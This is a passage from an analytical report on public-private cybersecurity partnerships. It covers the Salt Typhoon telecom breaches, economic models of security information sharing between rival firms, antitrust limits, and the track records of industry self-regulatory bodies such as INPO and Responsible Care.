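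So the contractors' difficulties may have come from a fragmented supply chain as much as from the kind of threat they faced. Telecommunications is a better test of whether the kind of threat matters, because a few large carriers run most of the important networks.

### Salt Typhoon

American phone companies have coordinated with the government since 1984 through a national centre set up to keep communications working in emergencies. The centre has also served as the industry's ISAC since 2000. Some carriers help write recommended security practices for their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

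In September 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American carriers. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Its targets included the phones of top politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

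The hackers mostly used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Two years before the discovery, the wireless industry's association had told the government that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile followed practices in line with the NIST framework. The partnership had a council, an ISAC, active members and an agreed list of good practices, but some of its largest members had left known weaknesses open.

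T-Mobile did much better than its rivals. It detected the hackers early and largely avoided a wide breach, as SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington State and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile was in the same industry and had the same regulator as its rivals, so its success must have come from something within the company, or from luck.

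The government had its own failings. A 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks. CISA kept it from the public until EPIC, a privacy group, obtained it through a lawsuit and released it in November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to pass mandatory standards and prevent the hacks.

That is possible, but the report's best-known warning was about SS7, an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Fixing SS7 alone wouldn't have kept them out, though a law that also made carriers fix known flaws might have.

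### A ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks. It based the ruling on a 1994 law that requires carriers to make court-ordered wiretaps possible and to prevent unauthorised ones. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would require a wide range of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

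Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In October 2025 they described what carriers had done voluntarily since the attacks, including fixing flaws faster, reviewing who had access to their systems and hunting for intruders. They also promised to share more information with the government and each other.

The FCC, under new leadership, reversed the ruling in November by two votes to one. It argued that the 1994 law covers interception inside a carrier's "switching premises", not security across its whole network, and that the FCC can't enforce the law without first adopting rules. It also said working with carriers was more effective than imposing the same requirements on everyone. The associations agreed, calling the earlier ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive" in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025).

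The legal argument may be right, but it doesn't show that voluntary measures are enough. The FCC's account of the carriers' progress relies heavily on their own letter, in which they say they took some of the steps only "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The FCC could have dropped the ruling and kept the proposed rules, which would have gone through public comment, but it withdrew both. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) said that the attack had shown how few incentives force companies to fix such weaknesses.

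The timing also makes the carriers' improvements hard to interpret. They made their commitments while a binding ruling was in force and they were trying to get rid of it. If firms cooperate most when they are trying to avoid rules, one might have expected the carriers to lose interest after the FCC withdrew the ruling.

Some cooperation continued. In May 2026, six months after the reversal, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced a new organisation, C2 ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive described it as a private venue for sharing sensitive information such as newly discovered flaws, with the companies' security chiefs on its board. C2 ISAC is meant to build on the older government-linked centre, according to TelecomTV's *US telcos partner for cybersecurity initiative*. Eight large companies had decided they needed a smaller group of their own, as in banking ten years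 earlier.

Government policy in 2026 has been mixed. In June the FCC required participants in the emergency alert systems to use strong passwords and firewalls and to install security updates promptly, as SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports. The January 2025 ruling had expected carriers to take some of these same basic measures across their networks.

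The main proposal in Congress for the networks as a whole is voluntary. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced in September would have companies and officials write a list of best practices within 18 months of its passage, and carriers could choose to have an outside assessor certify them. Federal officials say Salt Typhoon is still a threat, and some worry that public apathy has weakened support for binding rules (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The apathy is understandable, since phone calls kept going through and most customers had no way of knowing whether anyone was spying on them.

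### Do these failures refute the common view?

Telecommunications had most of the characteristics that are supposed to make a partnership work: a few dominant companies, old industry associations, decades of work with government and a common enemy. These were not enough to get the carriers to fix even the flaws that everyone knew about.

Someone who holds the common view could reasonably reply that the carriers lacked one characteristic. They had a regulator but few binding rules on network security, whereas banks and power companies had both rules and inspections. The defence contractors are only a partial counterexample, because they had binding requirements in 2018 but hardly anyone checked whether they complied.

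The kind of threat is probably also part of the explanation. The same phone companies have long worked together to restore service after disasters. An outage costs a carrier money and angers its customers, while hackers spying on a politician's calls cost it much less. Since the companies, associations and regulator are the same in both cases, industry structure can't explain why cooperation seems to work better against outages. Keeping out Chinese intelligence is also harder than repairing cables after a storm, but carriers could probably have done more, since the hackers used known flaws and T-Mobile detected them early.

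These two explanations are compatible. In the theft example, where the firm bears only 20 of the damage, a fine of just over 6.6 would make protection worthwhile whatever the partner did. Regulation matters more for quiet theft because it makes the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

The common view is wrong if it means that an industry with the right structure will cooperate against any threat. It may still be right about threats that harm the firms themselves. But a defender of this narrower view could explain away any failure by deciding afterwards that it involved the wrong kind of threat. Aurora is also evidence against it, because most of the utilities in FERC's sample didn't finish the recommended work even though their own generators were at risk.

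C2 ISAC is a chance to test the narrower version in advance. Its founders name state-sponsored espionage among the threats, and no rule required them to set it up. If firms won't protect themselves against harm that falls on others, its members can be expected to share warnings readily but make expensive repairs slowly. If they start fixing known flaws much faster while the rules stay the same, then publicity about a quiet theft can partly substitute for regulation.

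## Does rivalry stop firms from sharing security information?

Several of the phone companies behind C2 ISAC compete for the same customers, yet they plan to tell each other about newly discovered flaws. Sharing carries some risk, since a rival can use news of a break-in to win customers, and helping a rival may strengthen it. But rivals also tend to run similar equipment and face the same attackers, so their warnings are often the most useful. In Atkins and Lawson's cross-sector interviews, rivalry was only a secondary factor.

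Economists have modelled security information sharing between rivals in two main ways, with nearly opposite results. Together, the models and the evidence from banks and security companies suggest that how intensely firms compete matters less than whether security information reveals something they compete on.

### Sharing as a way to save money

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, treated sharing as a way to make security cheaper. In their model, each of two firms chooses its security spending, x, to make the following total as small as possible:

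P × L + x

P is the chance of a breach and L is the loss from one. P falls as the firm spends more and as it learns more from the other firm. How much it learns depends on how much the other firm spends and what portion of its findings the other firm shares.

Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security if they shared nothing, but each shares a quarter of its findings. In the simplest version of the model, findings that cost one firm 1 to produce replace 1 of the other's spending. Each firm then spends 8 and receives findings worth 2 from its partner, so both are as safe as before and spend a fifth less.

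The trouble starts when firms can choose whether to share. A firm's chance of a breach is the same in all four cases below, so the table shows only its spending:

| | Other firm shares | Other firm doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 8 | 10 |
| Firm doesn't share | 7.5 | 10 |

If one firm stops sharing, the other must spend 10 again, and a quarter of what it learns still reaches the firm that stopped, which therefore spends only 7.5. Each firm has the same reason to stop, and if both do, each spends 10. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms won't share at all without some further incentive. A firm whose partner doesn't share does equally well whether or not it shares, but even a small cost of writing reports would give it a reason not to.

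The model assumes that firms can share information at no cost. A firm withholds information because sharing it would let the other firm cut its security budget, leaving that firm with less information to share in return. That is plausible for expensive research, such as months of testing a new firewall. It is less plausible for a list of malicious servers, since a bank is unlikely to shrink its security team because another bank sent it an address. If sharing doesn't change how much the other firm spends, a firm in this model has no reason to withhold information.

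Sharing can also change firms' risk of a breach. Under another formula from the same work, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach spends 9 on security when it acts alone and has a 10% chance of being breached. If two such firms each share three-quarters of their findings, each spends 4 and its chance of a breach falls to 5%. But Gordon and colleagues also constructed a case in which sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. Sharing still leaves that firm better off, but it doesn't help a government that wants fewer breaches.

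One proposal to fix the incentives is to charge each member of a sharing centre for the other members' losses. Each member would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would expect the others to suffer if everyone behaved ideally. A firm would then gain from every breach it helped another avoid. But the centre would have to verify each member's losses and know how spending affects each member's risk. A firm that hides break-ins from its rivals is unlikely to show its accounts to a centre those rivals belong to.

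The model has little to do with rivalry, though people often cite it in discussions of competing firms. Gordon and colleagues pointed out that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has an obvious reason not to help, but they deliberately left that incentive out of the model to study "more subtle barriers". Their result is about free riding and would apply equally to two firms that don't compete.

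### Sharing as a way to support prices

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put competition for customers at the centre. Two firms sell similar products. They first decide how much to invest in security and what proportion of their security information to share, and then they set prices. A firm's sales are:

q = a − b₁p + b₂r + B

Here a is the starting level of demand, p is the firm's own price and r is its rival's price. b₁ measures how many sales the firm loses when it raises its price, and b₂ measures how many it gains when its rival raises its price. Customers see the products as close substitutes if b₂ is close to b₁, while each firm has its own separate market if b₂ is zero.

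B is the effect of security on demand. When a firm shares more, its customers are more likely to hear about its break-ins, and some leave. But the rival's customers become more confident, because they know the rival is learning from the firm.

It may seem odd that a firm would want to make its rival's product more attractive. It does so because a rival with more demand raises its price, which lets the firm charge more too. Suppose that sharing takes 1 from the firm's own demand and adds 3 to its rival's. If a is 10 and b₁ is 1, the results are as follows, leaving out the cost of security:

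| b₂ | Firm's price without sharing | Firm's price with sharing | Change in firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (distant substitutes) | 5.56 | 5.20 | −3.8 |
| 0.8 (close substitutes) | 8.33 | 8.45 | +2.0 |

The same sharing can be profitable for a firm when its product is a close substitute for its rival's, and lose money when it isn't. Even when the products are nearly identical, sharing is profitable only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's demand as it takes from the firm's own.

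Gal-Or and Ghose concluded that sharing alliances are more valuable in more competitive industries. They also found that larger firms share more, because an improvement in security applies to more sales. When one firm shares more, its rival shares and invests more too. If one firm commits first, both share more than if they had decided at the same time. A big firm that starts sharing early could therefore lead others to share, even if it never pays for a sharing centre as Olson's large member would.

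### Does competition really increase sharing?

The two models give different answers largely because their authors made different assumptions about what sharing does to the other firm:

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Do the firms compete for customers? | No | Yes |
| Main benefit of receiving information | Cheaper security | More confident customers |
| Response when one firm shares more | The other spends less on security | The other shares and invests more |
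| Sharing without outside incentives | None | Some, but never everything |

The second model is optimistic partly because of its assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that a little sharing does more good than harm, which guarantees that firms share something. They also assumed that sharing reassures customers. If it instead makes customers nervous and lowers demand, the firms share nothing in any outcome where both behave alike.

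The finding about competition is also narrower than it sounds. In the example, firms that sell close substitutes charge more than firms that sell distant ones, whereas most people would expect tougher competition to lower prices. Prices are higher because raising b₂ in the formula increases total demand as well as the overlap between the products. Competition also shows in how readily customers leave when a firm raises its price (b₁), and Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share less as b₁ rises. The model gives good reason to think that rivals can gain from sharing, but not that fiercer rivalry generally leads to more of it.

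Free riding can also return when a firm's security costs rise with its sales. Some companies, for example, pay an outside security provider according to how much business they do. Information that makes security cheaper then lowers the cost of each sale, so a rival that receives it can cut its prices. When Gal-Or and Ghose added such costs to their model, both firms had less reason to share.

Electricity fits the model poorly. In the model, firms stop sharing as b₂ falls toward zero, because neither gains from the other's higher prices. But power companies that serve separate areas lend each other cybersecurity specialists in emergencies. They may expect help in return or fear the same attackers, and the model includes neither motive.

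### What banks don't compete on

American banks compete hard for deposits and borrowers. But Jason Witty, chief information security officer at U.S. Bank, said banks realised long ago that "we don't compete on safety and soundness" (American Banker, *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*). A rival can't learn a bank's interest rates, or which borrowers it hopes to attract, from the address of a malicious server. A bank that shares the address gives up very little, and may prevent a failure that would frighten its own depositors.

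Witty was describing a general willingness to share, but banks were still choosy about whom they shared with. American Banker also reported that banks were increasingly forming subgroups within FS-ISAC, where similar institutions could discuss common concerns. This may reflect distrust of the wider membership, or just a wish for more relevant information. FS-ISAC tries to reassure members with the Traffic Light Protocol, which its *Who we are* calls its "trust model". The protocol's colour labels set how far recipients may pass a message on. A red label, for example, limits it to the people who took part in the exchange.

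Many of the financial firms that cooperate aren't direct rivals. Garcia (2015), the director of the industry's sector council, told Congress that the council involved 65 of the largest financial firms and industry associations, representing commercial banks, clearinghouses, stock exchanges, insurers and credit rating agencies. A clearinghouse, which settles transactions between banks, needs those banks to be secure and doesn't compete with them for deposits. Some of the cooperation in finance is therefore between suppliers and their customers.

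Finance's reputation is also stronger than the evidence for it. *Cooperation amidst competition*, by Atkins and Lawson, draws on public documents and in-depth interviews with people closely involved to trace how and why the industry's collaboration with government took its current form. Atkins and Lawson note that how well the industry has done "remains poorly understood", and they think the remaining gaps reveal limits in the government's policy toward the sector. Finance is therefore good evidence that rivals can build a lasting partnership, but weaker evidence that they tell each other everything they should.

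A study of competing Polish banks also suggests that rivals need some encouragement to cooperate on security. Szlęzak (2026) recommends that the banks set up formal systems for sharing information, and expects these to reduce losses and regulatory fines and to strengthen customers' trust. Szlęzak also suggests that regulation should reward secure collaboration over pure competition.

Experts interviewed for *Understanding the plural landscape of cybersecurity governance in Spain* said companies in Spain agree to share with other companies and public bodies only when they see a severe risk to their assets. One expert said collaboration grew during WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in 2017. In a crisis like that, a company probably worries more about restoring its computers than about what its rivals might learn. Cooperation between public bodies and operators of essential services is compulsory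 in Spain, and it led to more trust. A legal duty may therefore help firms overcome their initial reluctance.

### When security is the product

Companies that sell security have much more to lose from openness. ISACA's *A Collaborative Approach to Cybersecurity* describes an attempt to get the banking and finance industry to set up a laboratory that would test and certify commonly used security software, much as independent laboratories test electrical appliances. The project failed despite considerable effort by leaders in the field. The article, written by one of the project's lead researchers, attributes this mainly to competition between security companies and the attitude of some large financial firms. A bad test result would have exposed a weakness in the products the security companies were selling.

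Gal-Or and Ghose mention another example. In January 2003 NGSS, a company that looked for software flaws, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of such flaws. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed its findings to third parties, including potential competitors. Knowing about an unpublished flaw is valuable to a company like NGSS because it can protect its own clients before anyone else can. A bank has much less to lose if another bank learns about a malicious server.

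Even so, security companies share some things. Nineteen technology companies announced the information technology industry's ISAC in January 2001. In 2024, a private cybersecurity platform supplied most of the indicators in CISA's free sharing service. A security company can share the address of a malicious server without revealing how it found the server.

### What each kind of information gives away

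Rivalry therefore seems to block some kinds of sharing much more than others. The following is a rough guide:

| Information | What a rival could learn | Would removing the firm's name help? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a malicious server | Almost nothing | Yes, though there is little to hide |
| Account of a break-in | That the firm's defences failed | Yes, if many firms belong |
| Unfixed flaw in the firm's own product | How to attack the product or outsell it | No, the product identifies its maker |
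| Design of the firm's own systems | Methods the firm paid to develop | Only a little |

Anonymity protects firms least in industries with few of them. If an ISAC with 7,000 members reports that hackers broke into one of them, almost nobody can guess which. In a group of five, the other members know the victim is one of four firms, and a detail about the equipment may reveal which one. A small group can meet and notice free riders more easily, but its members have a harder time admitting a failure anonymously.

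Personal trust or a strict confidentiality agreement can partly make up for this. However, a firm also has to trust the centre's security, because shared information can leak even if no rival discloses it. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

Firms also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to rivalry. Interviewees in the power industry described a fear of regulators, and the Center on Law and Security (2016) points to the risk of lawsuits. A company might be willing to tell a competitor's security team about a break-in but still worry that the report will reach a customer's lawyer.

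Firms that are willing to share information may still not fix their weaknesses. The phone companies that Salt Typhoon hacked could have fixed known flaws without telling their rivals anything about their prices or networks.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who meet to discuss security may also worry about antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. The worry is greatest in industries with few firms, because the same few people could easily agree on prices too.

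The example with two firms shows why the concern is reasonable. If their products are distant substitutes, the firms would charge 5.56 when competing and 6.25 when colluding. If the products are close substitutes, collusion would raise the price from 8.33 to 25. So in this model, the firms that gain most from sharing security information also gain most from fixing prices. Gal-Or and Ghose argued that government should encourage firms to coordinate on security, because it would benefit society, but that the law should stop them from colluding on prices.

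In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Their statement did not change the law, and private companies can still bring antitrust lawsuits.

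The information-sharing law of 2015 went further by exempting firms from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, though price-fixing and boycotts remained illegal. Congress has let that law lapse and then revived it only for short periods, so firms can't be sure how long the exemption will last.

Both the statement and the exemption mainly cover exchanging information and helping each other against attacks. They give much less protection to agreements about how firms will do business. Kunreuther and Heal, for instance, suggested that airlines could refuse bags from any airline that didn't screen them. That would be a joint refusal to deal with a competitor, which can break antitrust law even if the purpose is safety. An agreement to delay new products until they pass a security test could also raise antitrust problems, because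 it would restrict what customers can buy. Customers in an industry of thousands could still buy from firms outside the agreement, but they would have no alternative if a market had only four or five firms and all of them signed. Agreements among a few firms, which are the easiest to reach, may therefore also be the hardest to defend in court.

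## What do trade associations add, and how long do they take to build?

Competitors who worry about antitrust law often meet through a trade association, whose lawyers can set the agenda and stop any discussion of prices. Comparing nuclear power with chemicals is the most useful way to test the common view that a mature association helps a security partnership work, because both industries responded to a disaster by policing themselves through a joint body. The nuclear body seems to have worked much better, although the chemical one belonged to a far older association.

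### What an association supplies

An established association has already done much of the routine work that a partnership needs. It has a list of firms and a contact at each one. Dues pay for staff who can organise an exercise or chase a company that hasn't answered a survey. Members can meet at the association's offices instead of a rival's. Chief executives often sit on its board, and they can approve spending that a security manager can only request. Some associations can also punish members, usually by expelling them.

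But the list of firms may have large gaps. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied about 1,500 American chemical companies, of which only 130 belonged to the industry's main trade association in 1990. Those 130 owned about a third of the plants, and the association's members made most of the industry's output. An official who worked through the association would have reached the companies that made most of the output, but fewer than a tenth of all companies. That is a drawback for security, because attackers can look for the weakest company.

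In finance, the information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, is separate from the lobbying associations, some of which date from the nineteenth century. It began in October 1999, about 17 months after a presidential directive encouraged industries to set up such centres. Its member firms now represent $100 trillion in assets, according to FS-ISAC (2025). In November 2025 its British arm took charge of the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, through which British firms and authorities share intelligence daily and coordinate during attacks. FS-ISAC had by then worked in Britain for nearly ten years, so the authorities could use an organisation that already had members and staff.

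The electricity industry's main advantage is access to top executives. Chief executives have led its sector council since 2013. They come from investor-owned, municipal and cooperative utilities, and they serve alongside the heads of the trade associations for all three kinds. Those associations date from the 1930s and 1940s. In 2016 the council set up a programme in which utilities lend each other cybersecurity specialists. Chief executives can promise staff to another company during a national emergency, which a security manager would struggle to do.

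### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. An accident at any one plant could turn the public against the whole industry, which is why Rees's history of the period is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

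About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other power companies reviews each plant. The visiting experts can take good ideas back to their own companies. The plant's chief executive hears the results in person, which can be painful. About 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010).

INPO also gives each plant a score, and a bad one can raise the plant's insurance costs because the industry's collective insurance company considers the score when setting them. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO can also involve the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered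 a shutdown.

NRC and INPO work closely enough that INPO wrote a section of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's board consists of utility executives, who might be tempted to go easy on each other. Partly for that reason, INPO also has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

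Nuclear plants improved. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. Rees treats this improvement as a success for self-regulation.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The figures come from its own president, who was explaining the model to a government commission. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners make more money when their reactors run for more of the year. Every company that operated a reactor joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

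Rees himself later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored its peers knew that the NRC could step in. The industry also had only a few dozen companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company risked little by letting another company's engineers look around.

The commission that heard from INPO's president was investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and considering a similar body for oil companies. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's president added that INPO can't advocate for the nuclear industry. This separates it from an ordinary trade association, which may not want to publish findings that its opponents could use.

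### A promise without inspectors

The chemical industry's crisis came in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies had reason to worry about careless ones.

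The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all members to accept it. Its six codes listed more than 100 practices on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and dealing with suppliers.

The codes required certain practices but set no performance targets. One required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they had to be, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so.

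Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. INPO faced the same law, but it could refer difficult cases to the NRC.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that plants must file with the EPA. They covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each plant by comparing its emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

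The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than the average for their branch. A programme that attracts polluters has more room to do good, but from 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. If it persisted for six years, it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

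The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990 the yearly decline sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also have been a "smoke screen" that made companies doing little look the same as those doing a lot.

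The finding that members improved more slowly is somewhat uncertain. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But membership grew only from 130 to 160, so few companies had changed status and the comparison was weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is better evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

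Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to deal with the problem that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, since it is already doing some of the work. That pressure shouldn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier than similar plants elsewhere, membership is a likely reason.

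By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The published study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, when pollution from all of them fell by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and some versions of its analysis found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee.

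The method also assumes that a company's plants don't learn much from each other about reducing pollution, which is awkward when judging a programme meant partly to spread good practice. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey taught their colleagues in Louisiana how to pollute less, the estimate could be wrong. But neither version of the study found an average benefit from membership, and neither did King and Lenox.

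### Accidents and outside certification

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership did reduce accidents, by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented.

The same programme may have reduced accidents without reducing routine emissions. This may be because an accident can kill a company's own workers and wreck its plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The codes may have helped managers prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do. If cybersecurity is similar, an association's code would do more to prevent attacks that shut down a company's operations than to prevent the unnoticed theft of other people's secrets.

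The association eventually added outside checks. Terry Yosie, responding for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a security programme verified by third parties. From 2005, members also had to get outside certification that they met Responsible Care's requirements.

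Third-party certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

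Certification might have had a small effect that these studies couldn't detect, or one that took longer than five years. The certifiers may also have checked the wrong thing, since a company can have an excellent management system on paper and still run a dirty plant. INPO's reviewers, by contrast, run nuclear plants themselves, and a poor review can raise a plant's insurance costs. I think consequences like this matter more than whether reviewers come from outside the industry, since INPO's mostly don't.

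King still considers impartial evaluation important. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective programmes also need pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and a forum in which members can change the rules. Responsible Care had such a forum from the beginning, with thousands of meetings a year, but its members didn't clean up any faster than other companies.

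### How long does it take?

Setting up a joint body can be fairly quick once something has frightened an industry or the government has asked for action:

| What came first | What the industry created | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Bhopal disaster, December 1984 | Responsible Care, October 1989 | 4 years 10 months |
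| Presidential directive, May 1998 | FS-ISAC, October 1999 | 17 months |
| News of the Salt Typhoon hacks, September 2024 | C2 ISAC, May 2026 | 20 months |

The four cases don't suggest that an old association makes an industry faster, though they are too few to establish a rule. The chemical association, which traces its origins to a handful of sulphuric acid makers in 1872, was by far the oldest body involved and took the longest. INPO was new, though the utilities behind it already knew each other well.

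Making a joint body effective takes much longer. Responsible Care had existed for more than 15 years before every member needed outside certification. INPO's president said even peer reviews were hard to establish at first. A young association could therefore be active for years before it can make a member do anything expensive. Frontier AI may be in this position, since its Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023.

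An existing association can still save time in a later crisis. Chemical companies had a mandatory security programme by October 2002, 13 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their association already had a code that members had to accept, so it could add security to that code.

### Are associations a cause or a result?

Industries often create strong joint bodies because they are already in trouble. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes had emerged only in industries that the public or government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Regulation can also prompt an industry to organize. The chemical association originally existed to protect its members from government rules they considered harmful. An industry that had never faced a disaster or a regulator would have less reason to build such a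 body.

If crises and regulation produce both strong associations and better security, the association may get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because the accident that led to its creation also led to tougher federal rules. Responsible Care allows a better comparison because many companies did not join, and their pollution fell at least as fast as the members'. According to Lenox, public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the industry's progress.

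Members can also benefit from an association that doesn't solve the underlying problem. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis than before it. This harm fell after the industry formed a self-regulatory body, apparently because outsiders became less inclined to blame the whole industry. Fewer accidents alone would presumably not have reduced the harm each one did to other companies.

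That helps the companies but not necessarily the public. An association can protect its members' reputations by improving their behaviour or by improving their image, and improving their image often costs less. The same could happen in security, where a government that sees an active association with a long list of recommended practices may stop asking whether anyone follows them.

Trade associations seem to help most when members already want to do something, such as avoid explosions or lend each other specialists after an attack. They are much weaker at making members do things they would rather not do, unless someone else penalizes those that refuse.

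### What happened when government support fell away?

If mature associations can sustain partnerships by themselves, they should cope better than young ones when the government withdraws. Since 2025, the US government has come close to testing this by abolishing the framework for joint meetings, letting the main legal protection for sharing information lapse twice, and cutting some of its own services.

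The first change was the end of CIPAC in March 2025. CyberScoop reported that CIPAC had brought owners of water, power and telecommunications systems together with the FBI and intelligence agencies. Afterwards, an association could still gather its own members, and an official could still phone a company. But groups of companies that met officials to give joint advice lost CIPAC's exemption from the law on open advisory committees.

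Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived 16 months later. Its councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The councils give companies a place to talk but can't protect them from being sued over what they share. DHS can create or abolish an advisory body, but only Congress can exempt companies from liability or antitrust law. Congress did so for threat indicators and defensive measures in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A council discussion about a company's staff shortages could easily fall outside that protection.

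The 2015 law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it about six weeks later, let it lapse again for a few days in early 2026, and has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. One of Peters's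 bills would also have protected companies from lawsuits over information they shared during the first lapse.

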